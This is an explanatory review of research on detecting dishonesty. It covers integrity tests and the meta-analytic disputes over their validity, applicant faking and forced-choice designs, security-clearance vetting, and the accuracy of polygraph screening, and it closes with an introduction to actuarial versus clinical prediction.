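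Leisge and colleagues conclude that the extent of dishonesty was relatively stable across tasks, but their evidence is weak. They tested whether each student's behaviour varied by more than a small threshold and found no significant excess, which does not show that it was stable. The numbers of students who overclaimed in every task or in none look close to what chance would produce. If overclaiming in one task had been unrelated to overclaiming in the others, 7 to 10 students would have done it every time and 6 to 9 would never have done it. (These are ranges because the published totals for tasks and for individuals do not quite match.) Honest mistakes may hide some real consistency, since a student who miscounted by one ball was recorded as dishonest.

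Within the picture task, the students were highly consistent, with a reliability of .94 across the 40 impossible pairs. As with Hartshorne and May's answer keys, people who faced the same temptation repeatedly tended to respond to it in the same way. Combining many responses also raised the reliability, since .94 over 40 items implies a correlation of only about .28 between individual items.

Honesty-Humility did not significantly predict who overclaimed. Each additional point on its five-point scale was associated with about 11 percent lower odds of overclaiming, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 51 percent lower to 61 percent higher. A sample of 63 is too small to contradict the larger body of evidence for the trait. The stakes were also low, since the students earned an average of €4.73 for the whole session.

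## Do integrity tests predict dishonesty at work when applicants can fake the answers?

Employers usually assess competence and integrity separately. A bank can check a prospective clerk's competence with a page of sums or a practice transaction. To judge her integrity, it can call former employers, look for a criminal record or give her an integrity test, a written questionnaire meant to identify applicants who are likely to steal or otherwise misbehave at work. Applicants, unlike most research volunteers, have a good reason to answer such a test falsely.

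Many American companies took up integrity tests after Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants in 1988. According to *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, between 5,000 and 6,000 businesses were using them, mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops. FindLaw, a legal information site, cites an estimate of up to 5 million tests a year.

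### What the tests ask

Overt integrity tests include direct questions about dishonesty. Some questions, such as "Do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?", measure attitudes, on the theory that thieves tend to see theft as common, excusable and seldom punished. Others ask applicants to admit to past thefts. A surprising number do, perhaps because they believe everybody steals a little and expect a denial to look like a lie.

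Personality-based tests hide their purpose. OTA's examples include the questions "how often do you blush?" and "do you make your bed?" and the true-or-false statement "you love to take chances". Publishers say the tests measure traits including responsibility, hostility and proneness to violence. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, suspected that most of these tests measure conscientiousness, meaning how dependable, careful and responsible a person is. The tests are meant to predict misconduct in general, including absence, lateness, drug use and damage to property as well as theft.

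### The dispute over validity

OTA found five studies in which employers gave applicants an overt test, hired them regardless of their scores, and later recorded which hires they caught stealing. Some employers also counted related offences, such as mishandling cash. The test's publisher ran each study.

| Study | People hired | Failed the test | Caught by the employer | Caught among those who failed | Caught among those who passed |
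|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 479 | 50% | 17 | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 3,790 | 59% | 91 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 527 | 67% | 33 | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 61 | 18% | 6 | 27.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 801 | 41% | 21 | 3.3% | 2.1% |

In every study, people who failed the test were more likely to be caught. In the largest, 75 of the 91 known thieves had failed, a sensitivity of 82 percent. But 2,145 of the 3,699 people with no known theft had also failed, so the specificity was only 42 percent. Hiring only those who passed would have cut the share of known thieves on the staff from 2.4 to 1.0 percent, but the employer would have turned away 59 percent of its applicants, 97 percent of whom had no known theft. The correlation between failing the test and getting caught works out to about .08.

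Test publishers replied, fairly, that many of the apparently honest people who failed may have been thieves whom nobody caught. If one employee in ten steals and the company catches a random quarter of the thieves, a test will correlate only about half as strongly with getting caught as with stealing. But detection may not be random. OTA noted that if the best thieves are also the best at passing the test, the observed correlation could be too low, too high or about right.

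Other evidence at the time was weaker still. Several companies reported that their stock losses fell after they introduced a test. At one company, the largest fall came within two months of a switch from lie detectors to integrity tests. The company had hired most of its staff before the switch, so better selection can't have been the cause. OTA concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted the claim that integrity tests predict dishonest behaviour.

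In 1993, Ones and colleagues pooled a much larger body of evidence in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. They contacted the publishers of all the tests they could find, and collected 665 validity coefficients covering 576,464 data points. Their best-known result is a correlation of .41 between applicants' scores and supervisors' later ratings of their job performance, based on 23 of those coefficients and 6,674 people. Across all kinds of misconduct, they estimated an average correlation of .47.

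Ones and colleagues also answered OTA's worry about honest people who fail. An employer with ten applicants for one job has to reject nine with or without a test, and most of the nine will be honest either way. Any valid test reduces both the number of good applicants rejected and the number of bad ones accepted. This is right about the employer's decision, but OTA was also concerned about what the employer concludes about the person it rejects. Someone who fails an arithmetic test might look for a job that requires less arithmetic, but no job is better suited to a dishonest person. And since scores are fairly stable, an honest person who fails one integrity test may go on to fail others.

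*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012), a second meta-analysis, produced much lower estimates. It included only the 104 studies that met professional standards for validating a test. Test publishers and outside researchers had written about equal shares of them. The table compares its main figures with the earlier ones.

| What the test had to predict | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
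|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .34 overall (.41 for applicants whom supervisors rated later) | .15 |
| Misconduct of all kinds | .47 | .32 |
| Misconduct that people admitted | .58 | .42 |
| Misconduct from other sources | .32 | .15 (employers' records), .11 (other people's reports) |

The test publishers and the team behind the 1993 analysis both replied in the same journal. For the publishers, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, took the new results as confirmation that the tests are related to misconduct, and attributed the more cautious conclusions to the study's limited scope. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that Van Iddekinge's team had used a partial database and included some scales that were not integrity tests.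 Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) defended their selection in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*. Of the studies from the 1993 analysis that they could obtain, only about 30 percent met their criteria.

### Why the estimates differ

Both teams found that integrity tests predict the misconduct people admit to much better than the misconduct other people observe or record. One reason is that employers miss a lot of misconduct. Another is that the test and the admissions are both self-reports. A frank person will admit to lax attitudes on the test and to a few thefts on the misconduct questionnaire, while a guarded person will admit to neither. The correlation between the two therefore reflects candour as well as dishonesty. Among current employees, Ones and colleagues put the corrected correlation between overt tests and admissions of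 general misconduct at .99. Psychologists almost never predict a separate behaviour that well, so the two questionnaires were probably collecting much the same information. OTA had also noted that confessing is itself honest, which makes confessions an odd way to check a test of honesty.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that integrity tests correlated more strongly with job performance in studies by test publishers (.27 on average) than in studies by others (.12). Publishers have an obvious interest in withholding unfavorable results, although they may also know better how to use their own tests. Ones and colleagues had looked for bias by comparing published with unpublished results and found virtually no difference. But that comparison can't detect a bias common to both groups, and test publishers produced much of the research in both.

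The third suspect is the statistical corrections. Besides allowing for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, meta-analysts may correct for *range restriction*. If a bank hires only applicants with high scores, the scores of its staff will vary less than those of its applicants, and a narrower range of scores produces a lower correlation. To estimate the correlation among all applicants, researchers use

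*r*′ = *Ur* ÷ √[1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)]

where *r* is the correlation among staff and *U* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of staff scores. The two corrections together can make a modest result look considerably stronger. In Ones and colleagues' predictive studies, which tested people first and measured their performance later, the average observed correlation with job performance was .19. Correcting for a reliability of .54 makes it .26. Their typical value for *U* was 1 ÷ .81, or about 1.23, which brings it to .31.

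These corrections still can't explain most of the gap. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also corrected for unreliability, and adding a range correction raised their estimate for job performance only from .15 to .18. Without its range correction, the .41 estimate would fall to about .34. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the two analyses using only studies that tested applicants first and measured their behaviour later without relying on self-reports. They concluded that the corrections, the rules for excluding studies and chance were all unlikely to explain the remaining differences. Neither team had documented every figure it used, so Sackett and Schmitt could not establish the cause.

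Some of the averages in the 1992 analysis seem fragile. When Ones and colleagues gave larger studies more weight, as is usual, the estimate for job performance was higher in studies that tested current employees (.37) than in predictive studies (.31). When they weighted all studies equally, the order reversed, with .23 for studies of current employees and .43 for predictive studies. One very large study in each group caused the difference.

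### The 2022 re-estimates

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument over corrections to almost every method that employers use to select staff. Meta-analysts had usually taken *U* from the few studies that reported it and applied it to all the rest. In those few studies, an employer had tested applicants and hired some of them. But in about 80 percent of studies, researchers tested people the employer had already hired by some other method.

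The size of the correction depends heavily on whether the employer hires on the test itself. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test, the spread of scores among those hired is 60 percent of the spread among all applicants, and the correction raises a low correlation by about two-thirds. If the employer instead hires the top half on an interview whose results correlate .50 with the test, the spread stays above 90 percent and the correction should be under 10 percent. Sackett and colleagues therefore recommended correcting for range restriction only when there is a sound basis for estimating it.

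*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists an average correlation of .31 between integrity tests and job performance, down from .41. Its figure for tests of general cognitive ability is .23, down from the .31 that Sackett and colleagues gave in 2022. The correlation for integrity tests varies widely between settings, with a standard deviation of .20, and would be below .05 in about one in ten, so an employer can't assume that the average applies to its own shops.

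Bobko, Roth and colleagues (*The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, 2025) object that the new list corrects some methods for range restriction and leaves others uncorrected. If an uncorrected interview and a corrected test both score .31, the interview may well be the better predictor. They want researchers to treat all methods alike and to report how much the results depend on the assumptions made. This is a strong objection to ranking methods by these figures, but a weaker defense of the old corrections, which assumed a degree of restriction that most of the studies are unlikely to have had.

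This later argument, including the figures of .41 and .31, is about how well the tests predict job performance rather than dishonesty, and supervisors judge performance by much else besides honesty. For theft that the employer detected, Ones and colleagues' estimate for overt tests taken by applicants was only .13. They thought this might be too low because they had no data on how reliable records of theft are, but assuming a reliability as poor as .30 would raise the estimate only to .20. For misconduct in general, the same kind of study gave .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based ones, while Van Iddekinge and colleagues' figure for employers' records was .15. Integrity tests probably predict dishonesty at work, but weakly.

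### How much do applicants fake?

Faking means giving answers that make one look better than one's true answers would. Researchers have measured it in two main ways. The first is to tell people to fake. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999), in *Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates*, pooled experiments in which people answered personality questionnaires either normally or with instructions to make the best possible impression. The instructions raised scores by about 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations, depending on the trait and study design. A rise of 0.9 standard deviations moves an average person above about four-fifths of honest respondents.

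These experiments show how much people *can* fake, so they measure a capability. Birkeland and colleagues (2006) examined what applicants do by pooling 33 studies that compared the personality scores of job applicants with those of non-applicants, often current employees. Applicants scored .45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and .44 higher on emotional stability, but only .11 to .16 higher on the other three major traits. The pattern varied by job. Applicants for sales jobs, for example, raised their scores most on the traits that salespeople supposedly need, which is hard to explain unless they were tailoring their answers.

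We would expect this gap between the two results if many applicants exaggerate less than they could. Some may think that lying is wrong, some may fear getting caught, and some may already believe the flattering answer. An average difference of .45 standard deviations could also mean either that everyone exaggerates a little, or that 30 percent of applicants exaggerate by 1.5 standard deviations and the rest tell the truth. The distinction matters to an employer because the ranking of applicants can change only if some exaggerate more than others.

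### Why validity can survive while the wrong people get hired

Ones and colleagues argued that faking does not destroy the validity of integrity tests, because the applicants in their studies had the usual reasons to fake and their scores still predicted their behavior. Their figures do show some distortion. The corrected correlation between scores on overt tests and admissions of theft was .54 among employees and .42 among applicants, which they took to mean that applicants were less willing to confess. Their main argument is sound but incomplete, because a validity coefficient describes the whole range of applicants, whereas employers often hire only from the top.

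Suppose that 30 percent of applicants fake and that faking raises each of their scores by 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose also that true scores are normally distributed and correlate .30 with later conduct, and that fakers are on average as honest as anyone else. Faking then adds 1.5² × .30 × .70 = .47 to the true-score variance of 1, so reported and true scores correlate at 1 ÷ √1.47, or .82, and the test's validity falls from .30 to .25. A researcher who compared the two validity figures might reasonably conclude that faking had done little harm.

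Faking does, however, change who gets hired. If the employer accepts the top half of applicants, fakers make up 52 percent of those it accepts. If it accepts only the top 5 percent, they make up 92 percent. A truthful applicant who would have made the top 5 percent if nobody had faked has only about a 12 percent chance of getting in. The employer loses less, because the average true score of the people it hires is still 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.06 without faking.

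This example assumes that fakers are as honest as other people. If they are more likely to steal, the fakers who reach the top of the list will be worse hires than the example suggests. One experiment found losses of the kind the example predicts. In *Faking and Selection*, Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton (2003) gave people a questionnaire on achievement motivation and then a task to perform. Some of them had an incentive to score well on the questionnaire, and in that group high scores predicted performance less accurately. When the researchers selected only a few of the top scorers from both groups combined, people with the incentive were more likely to be selected and performed worse on average. The researchers discuss using such questionnaires to screen out the lowest scorers instead of picking the highest, since few fakers score that low.

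### Remedies for faking

A *lie scale* is a set of test items about virtues that almost nobody has. Someone who claims never to have been late, been angry or told a lie is probably exaggerating, and may be exaggerating elsewhere in the test. Many publishers include a lie scale, and some subtract points from the main score of anyone who claims too many of these virtues.

Subtracting the influence of a lie scale from integrity test scores rarely helps, partly because lie scales also pick up real differences in personality. Careful and even-tempered people can truthfully claim more small virtues than others can, so the correction penalises them for honest answers. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss found that lie scale scores were practically unrelated to job performance, and that removing their influence barely changed the validity of personality tests. For example, if a lie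 scale correlates .20 with an integrity test and not at all with later conduct, fully removing its influence raises the test's validity from .30 to only .30 ÷ √(1 − .20²), or .306.

*Social Desirability Corrections in Personality Measurement* (Ellingson, Sackett and Hough, 1999) tested whether the correction helps employers select the right people, using data on people who had answered the same questionnaire both honestly and with instructions to fake. The correction brought the average faked score back towards the average honest one, but it did not recover individuals' honest scores and did little to improve the choice of whom to select. A lie scale may therefore show that a group of applicants is exaggerating, but an employer can't use it to work out how far to mark down any one of them.

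A cheaper method is to warn applicants that the employer can detect false answers and will reject anyone it catches. In *Do Warnings Not to Fake Reduce Faking?* (2003), Dwight and Donovan found that warnings lowered scores by about .23 standard deviations on average, around half the difference in conscientiousness scores between applicants and non-applicants. Warnings that mentioned consequences seemed to work best. But warnings probably have more influence on people who take threats seriously than on people who have gotten away with ignoring them before, so they may lower the wrong people's scores.

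### Making applicants choose

A *forced-choice* test is designed to make faking harder. It might ask an applicant whether "I keep careful track of money" or "I stay calm when customers shout" describes her better, instead of asking how far she agrees with each statement. If the two statements sound equally attractive, she can't improve her score by agreeing with both. Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, found that scores on forced-choice tests rose by an average of only .06 standard deviations when the stakes were high.

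The simplest scoring method gives an applicant a point on whichever trait she chooses, so everyone ends up with the same total. A clerk who is very honest and very calm can get the same scores as one who is neither. The scores show which of an applicant's traits are stronger than her others, but an employer needs to compare her with other people.

The fixed total also distorts the statistics. Suppose a test has *k* scales with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another. The variance of the total is then *k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ². The total never varies, so this must equal zero, and

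ρ = −1 ÷ (*k* − 1)

With five scales, the average correlation between them has to be −.25, even if people who are high on one trait tend to be high on the others. For the same reason, the scales' covariances with any outcome have to add up to zero. If honesty and calmness both predict good conduct, some other scale must appear to predict bad conduct. Since the scores can't all rise together, a small average increase in scores on this kind of test is only weak evidence that nobody has faked.

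Newer statistical models avoid much of this problem. They treat each choice as a comparison between the strengths of two underlying traits, and estimate the strength of each trait from the whole pattern of choices. They work best when some pairs set a flattering statement against an unflattering one, because those choices reveal something about a person's absolute level. But any applicant can see which answer the employer wants in those pairs. Test designers therefore have to give up some resistance to faking to get scores that allow a fair comparison between people.

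Chatbots have weakened this defence. To fake a forced-choice test, an applicant has to work out which of two attractive statements matters more for the job, and people differ in how well they do that. In *Can a Computer Outfake a Human?*, Phillips and Robie (2024) gave four language models a job description, asked them for ideal answers to an ordinary personality test and a forced-choice one, and compared the results with those of students given the same task. OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, performed best on both tests. Anyone who takes a test at home can now have a chatbot choose the answers, and later models are more capable. The study did not estimate how many applicants do this.

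Replacing the questionnaire with an online interview does not remove the problem. In *ChatGPT, Can You Take My Job Interview?* (Canagasuriam and Lukacik, 2025), 245 people recorded video answers to interview questions. Some answered unaided, some read out the chatbot's answers word for word, and some edited answers that the chatbot had tailored to their CVs. Raters judged both groups of chatbot users less honest but gave them considerably higher marks for content and overall performance, so an employer who scored only the content would favour them.

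### Checking records instead of answers

Governments rely mainly on records and interviews to decide whom to trust with secrets. In the United States, an official may be fully qualified for a post and still fail to get the security clearance it requires, because agencies judge qualifications and clearance separately. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court described the clearance decision as an attempt to predict whether a person might compromise sensitive information, under pressure or for other reasons, and not as a verdict on the person's character. The decision is therefore a judgement of propensity that explicitly includes the situations a person may face.

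Since 2017, adjudicators across the US government have followed the same 13 guidelines. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For example, unpaid debts count against an applicant, but less so if she fell ill and is now repaying them.

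Adjudicators make what the guidelines call a whole-person judgement rather than adding up points. They weigh how serious the conduct was, how long ago and how often it happened, how old the person was, why she did it, whether she has changed, and how vulnerable she is to coercion. They resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant. The government in effect accepts many false positives to miss fewer spies, which it can do because nobody has a right to a clearance.

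Applicants for a security clearance also fill in a long questionnaire about themselves, but faking it is riskier than faking an integrity test. Investigators check the answers against court files, credit reports and interviews with neighbours and colleagues. A deliberate false statement is a crime, and under the guideline on personal conduct it can be a reason to refuse clearance even if the fact the applicant hid would not have been a reason.

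Nobody can calculate a meaningful validity coefficient for this process, because espionage is extremely rare and agencies never find out whether the people they turned away would have betrayed them. A judgement made when someone is hired can also go out of date. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when a divorce had left him short of money. A few years later, while on a government salary, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, but he was not arrested until 1994.

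For decades, agencies dealt with such changes by reinvestigating people with top secret clearances every five years or so, and those with lower clearances less often. They have been replacing this with *continuous vetting*, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial, travel and other records and alert an investigator when something new appears. Continuous vetting would have been much more likely to notice Ames's debts in 1985, although most people with debts are not spies and an investigator would still have had to distinguish him from the others. It can do little to detect a propensity that leaves no trace in the records. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001 out of conviction and took almost no money.

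## Can a polygraph identify people who are lying or hiding something?

Background checks reveal little about a spy like Montes, and applicants can lie on questionnaires. Several US agencies therefore also use the polygraph, or lie detector, which records a person's bodily reactions while she answers yes-or-no questions. Sensors usually track her breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of her skin, which rises when she sweats.

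Polygraph examiners try to detect lying indirectly, on the theory that it causes fear or some other arousal, which changes the machine's readings. The most thorough assessment of this theory is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a committee of scientists advising the US government. It found that the states associated with lying affect the readings, but that truthful people can experience the same states. Someone may sweat because she is lying, because she fears a false accusation, or because the examiner has made her angry.

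People who expect others to suspect them may be especially likely to react in this way. In 1,141 examinations from a Defense Department training school, truthful Black examinees had significantly more false positives, proportionally, than truthful white ones. However, nobody had published a report on those data, and another study of 375 examinations found no reliable difference in accuracy by race.

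### Two ways of asking the questions

Some people react more strongly than others to everything, so examiners compare a person's reactions to different questions. The oldest method compares reactions to "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" with reactions to questions such as "Is today Monday?" But an innocent person may also find the first question more upsetting.

The *comparison question test*, now the most common type, tries to give innocent people something else to worry about. Suppose a bank suspects a clerk of stealing from the safe. The examiner first interviews her, usually for half an hour to two hours, and goes over the questions. He also tries to convince her that the machine will catch any lie. He may ask her to lie about something trivial and then show her that the machine detected it. Some examiners rig this demonstration.

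The examiner mixes *relevant* questions about the missing money with *comparison* questions about common misdeeds, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" He expects her to answer no to the comparison questions, and to be lying or at least unsure when she does. He judges her deceptive if she reacts more strongly to the relevant questions and truthful if she reacts more strongly to the comparison questions. If there is little difference, the result is inconclusive. After a deceptive result, he usually questions her further and may press her to confess.

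This method works only if an innocent clerk worries more about a pen she once took home than about an accusation that could get her fired. Some innocent people probably do, particularly if they trust the machine. But a clerk who realises which questions matter, or who doubts the examiner will believe her, has good reason to react to the questions about the accusation.

The *concealed information test* avoids this assumption by testing whether a suspect recognises details of the crime. The examiner might ask how a burglar got in, and offer the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony and a room on the second floor. An innocent person may be frightened throughout, but has no reason to react most strongly to the correct answer. If all five answers seem equally likely to her, she will do so one time in five. With six such questions, the probability that she reacts most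 strongly to the correct answer at least four times is

P = 15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.017

The examiner can therefore estimate the false positive rate in advance. This is impossible with the comparison question test, because nobody knows how much an innocent person will fear each question.

The calculation fails if the details have appeared in the news or if one answer stands out. The test also requires the culprit to have noticed and remembered the details. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) cites field studies in which the concealed information test missed many guilty people, and notes that investigators rarely have suitable facts. Even in Japan, the only country where police use the method widely, they used it in about 0.6 percent of criminal cases in 2018. An agency that wants to know whether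 any of its staff are spies usually has no particular act to ask about, so it has to rely on one of the other methods.

### The National Research Council's review

The National Research Council found 57 studies good enough to estimate accuracy from. Fifty were laboratory studies, with 3,099 examinations, in which typically some volunteers committed a mock crime and lied about it. The other seven used 582 examinations from the files of police and private examiners. The median AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field. The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents detect lies at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". But results varied widely. With cut-offs that wrongly flagged about 10 percent of truthful people, different studies caught between 43 and 100 percent of liars.

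Even the studies the committee accepted were mostly below the standard American science agencies usually require for funding, and the committee thought they overstated accuracy. Laboratory volunteers had little to lose, and conditions were more uniform than in real investigations. Field researchers often had to rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, which can make a useless test look excellent. For example, suppose 100 guilty suspects take a test that is no better than tossing a coin. Fifty fail, and 20 of those confess when the examiner interrogates them. The 50 who pass go home without confessing. A researcher who counts only the confessed cases will find that the test was right all 20 times. The psychologist William Iacono published a thought experiment like this in 1991. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), a reply in the polygraph profession's own journal, disputes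 it.

The committee also warned against applying these figures to employee screening. Screening questions have to be general, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An honest official who once talked too freely at dinner may not know the truthful answer. General questions also resemble the comparison questions, which probably makes the two sets of reactions harder to tell apart.

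Few studies had tested screening itself. In one study of 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, the AUC was .81, though the study fell short of the committee's standards. The questions covered criminal and traffic convictions, bankruptcy and recent marijuana use, all far more common than spying. The AUC was higher, at .90, in a Defense Department study of a test for espionage and sabotage. But when truthful people failed that test, the examiners could look for an innocent explanation and drop them from the study, which hid some of the false positives.

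When an agency screening job applicants catches one lying about past drug use, it still has to infer whether this makes her more likely to betray secrets. With a perfect lie detector, the agency could learn what she believed she had done, but not her propensity to spy.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee considered an example in which 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and the test has an AUC of .90, which is better than it expected in practice. With the low cut-off in the table, the test catches most of the spies. With the high cut-off, an employee has to react more strongly to fail, so fewer employees do.

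| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Positive predictive value | 8 ÷ 1,606 = 0.5% | 2 ÷ 41 = 4.9% |

At the low cut-off, the agency has to investigate about 200 loyal employees for each spy it catches. At the high cut-off, it investigates only 41 people but misses eight of the ten spies. If half of the 10,000 were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, 83 percent of those who failed at the low cut-off would be guilty, and 98 percent at the high one. A failed test can therefore be much stronger evidence of guilt for a detective than for a security officer, even if the test is equally accurate for both.

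Passing is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. At the high cut-off, it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council found that many officials in counterintelligence and polygraph programmes believed that passing "cleared" a person.

Doctors often screen patients with an imperfect test and then give those who test positive a more accurate one, but security agencies have no more accurate test to give employees who fail a polygraph. Repeating the polygraph at the low cut-off would reduce the number of loyal employees under suspicion from 1,598 to about 256 if errors on the two occasions were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since someone who failed because she was nervous is likely to be nervous again.

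Several agencies seem to have set a high cut-off for failing an examinee. The Defense Department reported that only 3 percent of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations produced significant reactions or substantive information. The agencies may be lenient partly because of what happened earlier at the CIA, where several hundred officers had unresolved results and some of their careers stalled for years.

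### Aldrich Ames and other spies who passed

Ames passed CIA polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991, and Montes passed a polygraph in 1994, while they were spying. By the committee's figures, a spy would have a 4 percent chance of passing twice at the low cut-off and a 64 percent chance at the high one, if the two results were independent. Ames's results are therefore unsurprising if the CIA was using a lenient cut-off. But a few famous cases can't establish how often spies pass, because the government keeps many of the relevant records secret.

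Three studies in the National Research Council's review found that psychopaths were no harder to catch with a polygraph than other people, although the studies were too small to rule out a difference. Some people think spies pass polygraphs because they have no conscience, and an opinion piece in Salon, *Pete Hegseth's polygraph theater* (2026), claims that sociopaths often do well on the test.

Countermeasures, which are deliberate attempts to distort the readings, are a better-founded worry. People can alter all the responses that the polygraph records, and some methods have worked in laboratories. The committee did not know whether these methods would fool an examiner trained to look for them. Spies have a strong motive to learn countermeasures and often have a foreign intelligence service that can teach them, so they may be harder to catch than the untrained volunteers in most studies.

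### The defence of the polygraph

The American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, responded to the 2003 review with its own survey. *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Validated Techniques* (Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) pooled 45 samples with 3,723 examinations. A British trade site, *Does the polygraph work*, gives the accuracy as .85 to .89.

Honts and colleagues later pooled 138 sets of data on the comparison question test. They found a correlation of .69 between whether people were lying and the examiner's verdict, counting inconclusive results as halfway between truthful and deceptive. With equal numbers of liars and truthful people and no inconclusive results, a correlation of that size would mean about 85 percent of verdicts were correct. Accuracy was higher in studies where people were more motivated, which challenges the view that the test will do worse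 when more is at stake. They note that people judging honesty without a machine are right only about 54 percent of the time.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, had already rejected claims of 90 percent accuracy, arguing that research had improved little since 2003 and that the true error rate was still unknown. Pooling more studies does not answer this objection if the studies share the same biases. Honts and colleagues reply that the critics have mostly speculated about those biases without demonstrating them. This disagreement matters for criminal suspects, but much less for screening. In the example of the ten spies, nearly everyone who fails is innocent, even though the assumed accuracy is close to what the defenders claim.

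Defenders also argue that the polygraph is useful even if it can't detect lies. Potential spies may avoid jobs that require a test, employees may behave better if they expect one, and people may confess because they think the machine will expose them. The National Research Council accepted that examiners had obtained serious admissions after background checks and ordinary interviews had found nothing, and that other evidence had confirmed many of these admissions. But some people confess before the examiner has switched the machine on, so confessions show that the interview is useful, not that the readings are accurate.

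The lack of known mistakes is also weak evidence of accuracy. One examiner told Minnesota's legislature that he had conducted more than 20,000 tests and nobody had ever shown him to be wrong (Center for Inquiry, 2005). But examiners usually test people when other evidence is weak, so few of their mistakes will be discovered.

Admissions can also mislead an agency about who is trustworthy. O'Neill (2026) took about a dozen polygraphs during 27 years at the CIA. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, he describes strong applicants who looked less reliable because they volunteered minor security lapses or drug use from decades earlier. As with integrity tests, a frank applicant may do worse than a guarded one. The committee thought deterrence was likely but found little scientific evidence on what produces it. Deterrence also depends on people believing that the polygraph works,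 and a foreign intelligence service can teach its agents not to believe this.

### The law and current use

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 banned lie detectors in most private employment, with exceptions for some security and pharmaceutical jobs and for employees whom an employer reasonably suspects of involvement in a specific loss. Congress passed the law largely because it doubted that polygraphs worked for screening, but it exempted the government, which still uses them to screen people.

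In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman accused of using methamphetamine wanted to tell a court-martial that he had passed a polygraph. The Supreme Court upheld a military rule against such evidence, noting that scientists disagreed about the polygraph's reliability. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that the Defense Department itself relied heavily on the polygraph. The decision did not ban polygraph evidence from other courts. According to Honts and colleagues, about half the states allow it if both sides agree, and New Mexico allows it without that agreement.

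Polygraphs remain central to clearance decisions at many national security agencies, and the Trump administration has also used them to look for leaks. O'Neill reports that the administration ordered a wave of tests across the executive branch in 2025. Salon reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's team proposed random tests for more than 5,000 Pentagon personnel that October. In August 2026, investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff over news reports about depleted munitions in the war with Iran.

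The polygraph is better suited to a leak inquiry than to general screening, because the examiner can ask about a specific disclosure and there are fewer suspects. But if one of the 50 was the leaker and the test was as accurate as in the committee's example, the low cut-off would flag about eight innocent people on average. Anyone who failed would have about a one in eleven chance of being the leaker.

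## Do statistical formulas predict violence and reoffending better than expert judgement?

Agencies that screen for spies rarely learn whether they judged someone correctly. Parole boards and psychiatric hospitals learn more, because many of the people they release commit further crimes and police record some of them. Researchers can use these records to compare methods of predicting who will reoffend.

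In *clinical* prediction, an expert weighs the facts about a person and reaches a judgement. In *actuarial* prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* likens the actuarial approach to insurance. Designers of actuarial tools look for facts that correlate with later violence and don't try to explain the correlation.

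### Meehl's case for formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the argument for actuarial prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He separated collecting information from combining it. Even if only an interviewer can tell that a prisoner is hostile, a formula can combine her rating of his hostility with his age and record. Meehl asked whether she or the formula should do this. He found about 20 studies comparing the two methods on outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and parole violations. The formula was at least as accurate as the experts in all but one study.

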